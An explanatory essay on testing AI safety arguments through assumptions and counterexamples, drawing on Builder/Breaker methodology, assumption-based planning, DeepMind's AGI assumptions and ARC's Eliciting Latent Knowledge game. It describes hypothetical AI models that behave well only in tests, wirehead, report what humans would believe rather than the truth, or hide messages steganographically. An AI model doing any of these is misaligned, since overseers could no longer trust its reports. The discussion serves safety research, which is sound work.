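# Testing the assumptions of a safety argument with counterexamples

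## What is a safety argument, and why write down its assumptions?

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from stated assumptions to the conclusion that a system or plan will not cause serious harm. Engineers make such arguments about reactors and aircraft. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, make them about AI systems, and often about training methods that nobody has tried yet. One way to check a safety argument is to list its assumptions and look for plausible cases in which one of them is false. If researchers find such a case, they have to decide whether the assumption is still probable enough to rely on.

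An assumption, in this sense, is a claim the argument relies on without proving it. An inference step is a move from claims already on the table to a further claim, and the conclusion is where the last step ends. An invented example has all of these parts. A company has built an AI system, wants to release it, and reasons as follows:

- The system passed its safety tests.
- A1: The tests cover every kind of situation in which the system could do serious harm.
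- A3: Graders recognise every serious harm in the tests.
- Therefore the system will not cause serious harm in use.

The first line is a test result that anyone can check against the logs. A1 and A3 are assumptions. The company may have good grounds for both, but the argument takes them as given. One inference step leads from the test result and the two assumptions to the conclusion.

A safety argument can be a few sentences at a whiteboard. A safety case is a safety argument written out with its evidence, for a particular system in a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers write safety cases, and notes that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that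 engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement. The company's argument is thin by that standard. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case.

### Why each assumption is a way to fail

Suppose A1 is false because the testers wrote scenarios about weapons, fraud and hacking, but none in which the system manages a hospital's drug orders. The system legitimately passes, but the result is no evidence of how it would handle drug orders. Or suppose A3 is false. In one test the system writes a program with a security hole, and the grader sees that the program runs and marks it safe. The system passes again. The company would get the same result if both assumptions were true, so it cannot tell from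 the pass alone which situation it is in.

If an assumption is false, the system may still be harmless, but the company loses its reason for thinking so. The argument needs both A1 and A3, so it fails if A3 is false, even if A1 is true. The same holds for any argument that needs all its assumptions. Adding an assumption can never raise the probability that all of them are true, and usually lowers it.

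One reason to write assumptions down is that nobody can attack a claim that nobody has stated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives others in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In it, a security professional tells an investor that every start-up needs a business plan, even though every plan turns out wrong. Writing the plan down lets the founders see whether their key beliefs can all be true together, which of them to test first, and which results should alarm them. Likewise, to test A3, the company with the AI system could plant known harms in the test transcripts, count how many the graders catch, and decide beforehand how low a count would make it withdraw the argument.

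Outsiders also need the list of assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the policies that AI developers publish for managing dangerous capabilities, and scores them partly on whether they state the assumptions behind their safety measures. One developer, which acknowledged that safety cases require many assumptions but left the details to other documents, scored 50 per cent on that criterion. The paper suggests assumptions that a developer relying on automated monitoring might state: that a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reaches its answers, that the people who attack the system in trials are skilled enough, and that the monitor does not collude with the model it watches. A sceptic can investigate each of these much more easily than the general claim that the monitoring works.

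### Five properties of a robust plan

Writing the assumptions down does not make them good ones. The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, lists five properties that the argument for a plan should have:

1. It states its assumptions clearly.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
3. There are as few assumptions as possible.
4. Each step of the reasoning is sound.
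5. The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

He calls a plan with such an argument robust. His reasons for the second and third properties are the same ones that emerged from the company's case. Doubt about an assumption is a chance of failure, and each further assumption adds another. The third property requires the amount that must go right to be small, which is different from having a short list of assumptions. The company could combine A1 and A3 into one assumption by joining them with an "and", but the system would be no safer.

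The fourth property is that the steps between claims are sound. A step is sound if the claim it reaches must be true whenever the claims it starts from are true (logicians call such a step valid). This requirement is separate from the truth of the assumptions, because someone can reason badly from true assumptions.

Without the fifth property, the other four would be easy to satisfy. "The system will do no harm while it is switched off" needs hardly any assumptions, and those are nearly certain, but it doesn't help a company that plans to use the system. A company can also narrow a guarantee less obviously, by promising safety only for the uses its staff happened to try. The assumptions then become easier to believe because the conclusion no longer covers most of what people wanted to know.

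Demski thinks one design that gets this right is the quantilizer, a proposed AI system that would choose at random among the better-scoring actions from some trusted source. An ordinary optimiser would instead take the single best-scoring action it could find. The proposal aims to avoid catastrophe while assuming as little as possible about what a catastrophe is. It offers a useful guarantee if some further assumptions hold, and people might be able to make those assumptions true.

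Demski only briefly discusses whether AI safety needs robust plans, and he grants that many endeavours do without them. In the discussion beneath his post, he says his main reason for thinking AI does need them is that failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. The more plausible a reader finds this, the more reason they have to insist on all five properties, and perhaps to ask for more. Demski adds in a footnote that having several arguments would be even better, because if one failed, another could still hold.

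### Builder and Breaker

People are often bad at finding flaws in what they have just made. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky's other dialogue of that year, describes an amateur who invents a weak cipher. When asked what could go wrong with it, he answers that a user who lost the password would never get the data back, because the encryption is too strong.

The method that Demski discusses divides the two jobs between two roles, Builder and Breaker. Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe. Breaker looks for counterexamples. A counterexample is a described case in which an assumption is false, or in which all the stated assumptions hold and harm still follows. The case of the grader who passed the program with the security hole is the first kind, because A3 is false in it. Two people can take the roles, or one person can alternate between them.

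Demski thinks newcomers tend to mistake Breaker's statements for predictions. His example is wireheading, in which an AI system that learns from a reward signal comes to manipulate the signal itself and neglects the task that the reward stood for. Someone who read a lot of alignment writing might conclude that researchers confidently expect such systems to wirehead. Breaker claims only that the reward signal cannot rule wireheading out, since a system that pursues the signal itself can earn just as much reward in training as one that pursues the intended task. If Builder proposed a plan that depended on the system wireheading, Breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

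Demski prefers to see the game between Builder and Breaker as cooperative, though it could be played as a contest with a winner. When safety researchers play, both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and the roles divide up the thinking. Each player tries to avoid a different kind of error, which Demski labels false positives and false negatives. He does not say which player handles which, but the natural reading is that Breaker guards against false positives, unsafe plans that everyone accepts as safe, while Builder guards against false negatives, workable plans that the researchers discard too soon.

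Because the game is cooperative, Demski wants Breaker to attack the central idea of a proposal rather than raise any objection that would win. The best counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible, so both players learn about a whole class of plans. He thinks even a fussy technical objection can be good news for Builder, because it suggests that Breaker found the informal plan plausible and now needs the details to judge it. The game therefore tends to start with rough plans and informal objections, and to become more formal as the plans improve.

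### Where the method comes from

Demski says that this is, to an extent, just the ordinary method of philosophy, and computer security has a long tradition of it too. In *The Security Mindset*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) complained that designers are so busy making systems work that they do not notice how someone might make them fail. He illustrated the habit of noticing such failures with a toy ant farm, which came with a card that the buyer posted to the manufacturer to receive live ants. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

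Yudkowsky took up Schneier's term in the 2017 dialogues and divided it into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is the skill of imagining attacks and blocking them. Yudkowsky describes the rarer skill as defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. His main illustration is a file of passwords. The ordinary paranoid hides the file somewhere hard to reach, or encrypts it and hides the key. Someone with the rarer skill dislikes having to assume that no attacker can read the file, and so stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a login against but that an attacker cannot use to log in. The designer may still protect the file as a second line of defence, but security no longer depends on keeping it secret. Yudkowsky describes a system's security as resting on a story about why the system is safe, which is a safety argument, and he wants that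 story to have as few assumptions as possible.

Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. He once suggested measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with no human watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. If the system suspends itself after a fixed amount of improvement and waits for a programmer's approval, the safety argument no longer depends on how fast it improves. The argument still depends on other assumptions, including that the suspension mechanism works.

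The terms "builder" and "breaker" come from the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI model to report what it knows about events that its cameras do not show. They organised their research as a game in which the builder proposes an algorithm and the breaker describes a scenario in which it fails. They used a worst-case standard, under which any coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, however improbable it is. Christiano had described essentially the same methodology in a post earlier that year. The three also acknowledge a related 2015 essay by Yudkowsky on the wiki Arbital, *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which defends trying to work out in advance which problems a more capable AI would raise. Compared with that essay, they focus more on the day-to-day work of research than on the philosophy behind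 it, and they are more willing to accept strange counterexamples. They do not claim that the method is necessary for aligning a powerful AI, but they use it in the role that proof plays in theoretical fields and experiment plays in empirical ones.

Demski brought the two lines together in 2022. In February he edited the *Security Mindset* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears. The entry already credits Yudkowsky's dialogues with three of the five properties: few assumptions, great certainty in each, and a meaningful guarantee. By September he had added the other two, a clear statement of assumptions and the soundness of each step. A Breaker most needs these two, because both kinds of counterexample depend on knowing exactly what Builder has assumed.

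Demski also loosened the worst-case standard, so that Builder can argue that a plan will probably not fail rather than that it can never fail. Breaker's job stays the same. If Builder thinks a counterexample is too improbable to matter, Builder must state this as an explicit assumption, which Breaker can then attack like any other. For example, the company could replace A3 with the claim that graders recognise nearly every serious harm in the tests, and weaken its conclusion to match. One careless grader would no longer refute the claim, so Breaker would have to argue that such lapses are common enough to matter.

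## How do researchers find the assumptions an argument needs?

The company that tested its AI system stated two assumptions, A1 and A3. Both can be true while the system still does serious harm in use, so the argument must also depend on at least one unstated claim, called a hidden assumption.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

Researchers start with a precise conclusion. "The system will not cause serious harm in use" doesn't specify which version of the system the company means, who will use it or for how long. Suppose the company words the conclusion more precisely and says that the version it tested will cause no serious harm while customers use it over the next year.

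The next step is to ask what would guarantee that. It would be enough if the system did no serious harm in any kind of situation where it could. The company knows that the system passed its tests. Given A3, that graders recognise every serious harm in the tests, the system did no serious harm in any of them. Given A1, the tests covered every kind of situation where it could have. The company still can't reach the conclusion, which is about customers, because everything it has established is about tests.

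The last step is to look for a case in which every stated assumption holds and the conclusion is false. A system that behaves well only in tests is such a case. The testers left nothing out, the graders missed nothing, and the system does serious harm a week after release. To exclude this case the company needs a further assumption:

- A2: The system behaves in use as it does in tests.

A2 can fail without any deceit by the system. Suppose every order in the drug-order tests carried a dummy patient number, and the system learned to double-check doses only when it saw one. Real orders carry real numbers, so it stops checking. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss a broader form of this problem, in which an AI system appears to pursue a different goal once conditions change. Its goal may vary with its inputs, or the developers may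 have misjudged the goal from the start and learn of their mistake only under the new conditions. (One could also say that orders with real patient numbers are a separate kind of situation, and blame A1. The company can draw the line wherever it likes, as long as one of the two assumptions clearly covers the case.)

After adding A2, the company can search for counterexamples again. If the system could do serious harm in some kind of situation, the tests included that kind of situation (A1), either the system did no serious harm there or the graders would have noticed (A3), and the system behaves the same way with customers (A2). Breaker might object that the company could retrain the system in March and change its behaviour. This objection fails because the conclusion covers only the version that the company tested.

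In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski asks Breaker only to find a hole in Builder's argument, not to work out everything that follows from Builder's assumptions. Builder can then fill the hole with a more detailed argument from the existing assumptions, or by making another assumption explicit. A more detailed argument would not have helped the company, because A1 and A3 are only about tests. Mathematicians also find unstated claims in proofs, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos called these hidden lemmas.

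### Assumptions that exclude a failure story

Sometimes a researcher adds an assumption because nothing else will exclude a counterexample. When Christiano plays both roles himself, he usually responds to a story about how a training method leads to disaster by changing the method. If every method he can think of fails, he adds detail to the story to see whether it contradicts itself or something he knows. The detail may also show that the story depends on something odd being true of the world. He may then assume it isn't true and discard every story that violates this assumption.

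One assumption he uses in this way comes from his earlier post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals people do not share, has a strategy for influencing the long-run future. The assumption is that a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

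The name "strategy-stealing assumption" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Competition between people and AI systems is not a symmetric game with fixed rules, so the proof does not apply and Christiano has to assume the result.

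The assumption rules out stories in which people have AI systems that do what they want and are as capable as any unaligned rival, but people still lose out because the rival's goals are easier to pursue. It does not rule out stories in which people never manage to build such systems. Christiano regards a failure of alignment as the most salient way for the assumption to fail. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai argued that it could also fail because human users make mistakes about how to pursue their own long-term interests, and an AI system that defers to them will inherit those mistakes, while an unaligned rival will not. Christiano grants the smaller point that unaligned systems may get a one-time advantage if they care more than people do about the distant future, but he does not think this changes the basic picture.

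Adding an assumption does not make the story any less likely, so Christiano wants researchers to say exactly what they are assuming and why the story's strangeness justifies ignoring it.

### Drawing the argument as a diagram

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of the two popular ways to do it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, published the third version of its *GSN Community Standard* in 2021. A GSN diagram has a box for each claim, called a "goal". Arrows lead down from a claim to the narrower claims that support it, and a "strategy" box explains how they do so. "Solutions" at the bottom point to evidence such as a test report. Engineers can add boxes for context, justifications and assumptions.

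The company's diagram would have "no serious harm in use" at the top. A strategy box below it would divide the claim by kind of situation, and each kind would get its own claim, such as "no serious harm when the system handles drug orders". The test log for each kind would go under its claim. A1 belongs beside the strategy box, because the division works only if the list of kinds is complete. A3 belongs beside the logs. A2 is missing from the diagram, but a reviewer could find it by asking of each arrow whether the lower box could be true and the upper one false. For example, the log for drug orders could be accurate and the system could still mishandle real drug orders.

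GSN is better at recording assumptions than at finding them. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for diagram software, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard, which makes software for safety cases, suggests using assumption boxes to mark uncertainty, or to mark claims that another party will handle. In both uses, the engineer already knows that the claim lacks support. Engineers can also add defeaters, which are recorded reasons for doubt, to the diagram. According to a description of the notation from the German research institute fortiss, a defeater can challenge any box, including strategies and assumptions.

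### Searching a plan for what it takes for granted

Many plans come without an argument that anyone could diagram. The American research organisation RAND developed a method for finding the assumptions behind such plans while helping the US Army think about warfare decades ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar and colleagues (1993) look for statements about what an organisation will do, and ask what the world would have to be like for that to be a sensible choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because an army could have stressed defence and presumably had a reason not to. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful, because hardly any army would plan otherwise. The researchers also interview the planners and look for gaps. If a plan relies on long-range weapons and never discusses what to do if they prove ineffective, the planners are assuming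 that the weapons will work.

Researchers found 23 assumptions in a 1990 draft of future Army doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They considered an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces was not important, because the Army would operate in much the same way without them. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine made little sense if they weren't. Of the nine assumptions the researchers printed as examples, they judged only the implicit ones arguably important.

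Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" for the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false during the period the plan covers. Planners should concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar's example is a dinner for two. The assumption that the other person is free that evening is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. For each assumption that is both, planners choose warning signs to watch for, take steps to keep it true, and prepare for its failure. The company's A2 is load-bearing, and it becomes more vulnerable each time a new version of the system is better at telling a test from real use.

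Dewar also recommends showing the list to people who did not write the plan, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. This reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions. Shah and colleagues similarly advise that the people who attack an AI system's safeguards against misuse should be separate from the people who built them, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

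It is hard to say how well the method works because, as Dewar admits, nobody can directly measure how many surprises it has prevented. He relies instead on cases from his own practice. In one, in late 2000, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was surprised, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. The case is good evidence that competent planners can overlook a large assumption, but weaker evidence that finding it will help them in time.

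### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The researchers at Google DeepMind who wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* published a list of their own. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their assumptions are about how AI will develop, unlike those in, say, a published safety case for training by debate, which concern one training method. There are five, and Shah and colleagues give evidence for each:

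1. **The current paradigm continues.** Developers will go on improving AI by scaling up computing power and data, by learning and search, and by finding more efficient algorithms. Shah and colleagues argue that these inputs drove past progress, can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030, and will keep paying off. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and the most detailed study they found concluded that power, chips, data and processing delays need not end that growth by 2030. They know of no mature rival paradigm, and think that existing investment and expertise would put a new one at a disadvantage.
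2. **There is no human ceiling.** AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people. It already far surpasses them at chess, Go and predicting the structure of proteins, and systems are becoming more general. The researchers also looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none, though they admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal".
3. **Timelines are uncertain.** Powerful AI could arrive by 2030 or much later. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2061, 2060 and 2047. Forecasters also have a poor record: a review of 95 predictions about AI could not distinguish the experts' from the non-experts'.
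4. **Progress may accelerate.** AI systems that do research could help build better AI systems, which would do research faster still. Economists disagree about how likely this is. In one simple model, where AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, growth keeps speeding up if the return on research effort is above 1. The estimate for computer chess is 0.83. For several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers conclude only that acceleration is plausible.
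5. **Capabilities grow approximately continuously.** Steady increases in computing power, data and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general ability, although progress could still be very fast by the calendar. Such jumps have been rare in other technologies that many people were working to improve. One study could predict scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times the computing power. Jumps on single tasks do happen, but the researchers found only a few in which a model went from guessing to over 90 per cent. They find the specific arguments for future jumps weak, and concede that no theory rules them out.

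Some of these assumptions matter more for safety than others. If AI stalls at human level, arrives late or never accelerates, the company will have prepared for dangers that did not come. The first assumption, that the current paradigm will continue, and the fifth, that progress will be continuous, can fail in more dangerous ways. Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced the current one. They also rely on continuous progress so that they can find flawed assumptions by testing as AI improves. A large jump could produce a system that their safeguards cannot handle before they could find the flaw.

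The list is also incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say their approach to misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models built by centralised developers. If such capabilities instead came from combining components that were each easy to copy, a criminal could rebuild one component without its safeguards. Even the first assumption on the list is easy to miss in the paper's extended abstract, which lists only four assumptions and mentions the current paradigm in a phrase within the one about the human ceiling.

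### Where listing stops

Someone could accept the test result and A1, A2 and A3, and still ask why the conclusion follows. The company might add a fourth assumption, that if all of those are true, the system will cause no serious harm. The objector could accept this too and ask the same question about the longer list. Lewis Carroll told a story like this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which the Tortoise has Achilles write down one such "if" after another and never accepts the conclusion. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion, and adding it to the premises is no substitute for using it. A list of assumptions can therefore be complete without including the rules of logic.

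An "if" of this kind is also a poor way to fix a real gap in an argument. Before it found A2, the company could have assumed that if the system passed and A1 and A3 were true, no serious harm would follow. The reasoning would then have been valid, but the company would not have known what to investigate. A2 provides something to investigate, because the company can compare the system's behaviour in tests and in use.

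A list of facts about the world has no natural end either, since every plan depends on the laws of physics and countless ordinary facts about people. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many, and that planners can never know when they have found them all. They advise erring on the side of inclusion. If the list has to be shorter, they suggest setting a stricter standard for what counts as important and involving the organisation's leaders in deciding what to drop.

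In the game between Builder and Breaker, the practical rule is to add detail only where the dispute depends on it. If Breaker doubts that graders can spot security holes, the company should separate that claim from the rest of A3 and defend it. It can leave "customer" undefined until someone describes a case that depends on who counts as one. The company does need to add detail to deal with the dummy patient numbers, because nobody can tell whether A1 or A2 is supposed to cover them until it says what it means by a kind of situation.

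## What counts as a counterexample, and when is one plausible?

The two kinds of counterexample match Breaker's two jobs in Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. One is to show that an assumption is implausible, as the forgotten drug orders might do for A1. The other is to show that the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions, as the system that behaved well only in tests did before the company added A2.

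Probability matters differently for each job. The possibility that the testers forgot about drug orders gives the company a reason to doubt A1 without making A1 false. The more likely such an oversight is, the stronger the reason. Demski asks whether the case makes the assumption less probable than Builder needs it to be. He adds that an improbable case can still count against the assumption if Breaker could obviously describe many more like it, because together they may be too probable to dismiss.

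Even a far-fetched case, however, can reveal a hole in the reasoning. Probability matters when Builder fills that hole with a new assumption. The company filled its hole with A2, and Breaker could then ask how likely A2 is to be true. So the players usually return to arguing about whether an assumption is plausible. The game that Christiano, Cotra and Xu played over latent knowledge shows how such arguments go.

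### The diamond and the camera

The game is about the SmartVault, an imaginary building that Christiano and colleagues fill with sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. An AI system runs the building. Part of the system is a predictor, a model trained to predict, from a camera's current view and a plan of action, what the camera will show if the system follows the plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they like.

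The system might find a plan that would produce a good video but lose the diamond, such as swapping the diamond for a convincing fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone, which the people watching the video do not have. They could install more cameras, but a clever enough plan might fool those too, and the researchers would rather not have to keep anticipating the plans their own security system might find.

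They want to ask the system questions instead, so they add a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer honestly when people cannot tell what happened.

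### The five steps of a round

Each round of the game has five steps. In the first round they went like this:

1. **Builder proposes a training strategy.** Builder suggests training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. **Breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail.** Breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones. A Bayes net is a web of variables, with probabilities that say how each variable depends on others.
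3. **Builder describes the reporter that training should produce.** Builder wants a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. The people might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor has one for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator looks through the points, finds the diamond and reports where it is in human terms.
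4. **Breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.** Breaker's candidate is a "human simulator". It takes the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.
5. **Builder can argue that Breaker's scenario is implausible.** Builder may ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

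If Builder wins the argument in the fifth step, Breaker has to find another test case. If Breaker wins, Builder has to propose another strategy, but can often revise the description of the good reporter first.

Breaker won the first round. People understand all the training cases, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to them. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when a plan leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal: the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, and nobody knows which reporter it would find. Under the worst-case standard, Breaker only has to show that gradient descent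 could find the human simulator.

Builder cannot reject the test case on the grounds that real AI models are not Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model would be much messier. But the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, so the strategy has to work in it, however unlikely the case is. They also think it would be odd for a strategy that fails with a tidy predictor to succeed with messy ones. Builder may, however, name an important feature of real learning that the simplified case leaves out and demand a test case that includes it.

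The rules also limit which stories Breaker can use. Christiano and colleagues ignore stories such as a reporter that answers every question correctly until 2022 and then answers "banana", because they expect that ordinary techniques for keeping a model from learning needless complications would prevent this behavior.

### What Breaker has to show

A wrong answer is not enough to defeat a strategy. The reporter might have misunderstood the question, or the predictor might have been fooled too. Christiano and colleagues require Breaker to show three things:

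- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that clarifies the words.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should be about something concrete that people easily understand, and the case should be a clear one.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

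A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake meets the second condition. A thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could disagree about when the original diamond was gone. The third condition avoids a similar disagreement about what it means for a machine to know something. Christiano and colleagues have no definition of knowledge, but they think they can do without one for now because every strategy so far has failed in cases where the model clearly knew the right answer. They would count it as significant progress if the only remaining counterexamples were ones that people could reasonably dispute.

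### Two repairs and their counterexamples

After losing the first round, Builder looks for better training data. One person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool a second person who watches the video, and then labels the data. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer will therefore get this case wrong, and training will penalise it.

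Breaker responds with a more thorough simulator, a reporter that still uses a human picture of the world but checks for all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and in those cases the direct translator also gives the wrong answer, so the labels no longer favour the direct translator. After training, the system that runs the vault might find an attack that depends on physics no human understands, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory through some property of its transistors. The thorough simulator's picture of the world doesn't include this kind of attack, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

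Builder then proposes improving people's understanding of the world by having AI assistants help them do science until they can model transistors as well as the predictor does. It is doubtful that anyone can train such assistants safely, but Christiano and colleagues assume that someone can, in order to see whether the strategy would work even then.

Breaker's next counterexample is that people and their assistants may need much more computing power than the predictor to learn the same things. The predictor learns through gradient descent, while they learn by forming hypotheses and testing them, and we have no particular reason to expect the two processes to be equally efficient. For example, training a model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why. The researchers want a strategy that needs only slightly more computing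 power than the unsafe system, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to build the unsafe one. Within that limit, people may never learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best human understanding achievable within the limit would pass training and still miss the attack.

Christiano and colleagues say a good reply would be for Builder to argue that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. Until someone makes a convincing argument of this kind, Breaker can answer "no" whenever Builder asks whether people could have learned some fact by a particular route.

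### When is a failure story plausible?

Christiano calls a story about how an algorithm fails plausible if its details can be filled in consistently with everything he knows about the world, even if the story is very improbable. If the story is only that a system fools its human judges, he might test it by asking how. Perhaps the system changes some settings in a way that opens a security hole, and sends an innocent-looking email that invites an outside attacker in.

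One story against imitative generalisation, the next repair after AI-assisted science, failed this test and was later improved. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for a new picture of the world for people to adopt, favouring pictures that they find believable and that let them predict the video accurately. In Christiano's story, an AI system has learned to model everything as atoms, and can easily read the video off its simulation. To predict the video as well as the system does, people would have to adopt all of its facts about atoms. A further statement about which atoms make up a diamond would not improve their predictions, and would make the picture slightly less believable because that statement could be wrong too. The search therefore leaves it out, and people can predict the video perfectly without being able to tell whether the diamond is there.

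On closer inspection, Christiano found that the story was inconsistent. The computer that runs the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself atom by atom, which is impossible. A small change fixed this. The system could reason about some parts of the world in rough, high-level terms and still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones or just alien to people. The statements linking its concepts to diamonds would still be missing. Christiano thinks this version could probably happen, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm, now knowing that the problem did not depend on simulating every atom.

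Rohin Shah, first author on the Google DeepMind paper with the five assumptions, could not see what this test would ever exclude. He described a story that seems to work against any algorithm. The designers fail to consider some circumstance, and the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in that one. Then the circumstance arises, and the system does something unsafe. Shah did not claim that this was probable, and he usually could not say what the circumstance would be. But there is presumably some way to fill in the details, so the story seems to pass.

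Christiano replied that this is basically where he starts. He then asks what about the rule and the circumstance makes the system kill people. As he adds detail, he may find that the story contradicts itself. For example, some other model might do better in training than the harmful one, so training would not have produced the harmful one. He can't specify everything, since a model may have a billion parameters, so he asks for more detail only a limited number of times and accepts the story as plausible enough if it survives. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah did not think they disagreed. He had meant only that he could not yet reproduce Christiano's judgements, not that the method was bad.

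Shah's objection does show that the test requires judgment. Two careful researchers could stop pressing at different points, and one would then discard an algorithm that the other kept. The SmartVault game leaves less room for such disagreement, because Shah's generic story does not meet Breaker's three conditions. It doesn't identify a question that the model answered wrongly, and it gives no evidence that the model knew the correct answer. Anyone using the story there would have to supply those details first.

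### The 2022 contest

By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had also considered penalising bad reporters for features of their internal computation, such as complexity. A direct translator might be simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only something like a dictionary, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Breaker answered that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows, until the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

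In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit better proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, but it had to overcome all the counterexamples the organisation had already published. The judges published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries.

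To decide whether a proposal had forced Breaker to find something new, the judges asked whether the counterexample that defeated it required a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world. Two cases of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks harmless, show how they applied this test.

Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers were useful to a second AI system, for instance one trying to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers should help with this, because they describe what the predictor has worked out. But a dishonest reporter could give the answers that people expect and encode the useful information in its phrasing. It could also encode a message in its choice of answers to questions that people are unsure about. The judges thought that such channels are essentially always available. Breaker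 did not have to assume anything substantial to use them, so these proposals received only honourable mentions.

Some entrants had anticipated the problem. They removed information from the phrasing or asked only questions with few possible answers, and they required all the answers to be consistent with one another. A reporter would then have to hide its message in its choice of a whole imaginary world that fits everything people can see. As a simple example, it could invent events on the dark side of the moon that have no bearing on any other question. The judges were not sure a reporter could do this in realistic cases with a feasible amount of computation. Breaker has to assume that it can, and the judges awarded these proposals prizes because they considered that assumption substantive.

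Both versions of the idea fail under the worst-case standard, which takes no account of how much Breaker has to assume. The judges' grades did take account of it, so they are a rough guide to which proposals were harder to break. The judges admitted that many of their decisions were fuzzy and that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. For one group of entries, the counterexample had the same structure as an old one but was technically different, and the judges were unsure whether to award a prize. In the discussion of the results, one entrant protested that the steganography counterexamples did not apply to their proposal. An organiser answered with a different counterexample, conceded that the judges might have misread the entry, and offered feedback on a precise description such as pseudocode.

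### Where the problem stands

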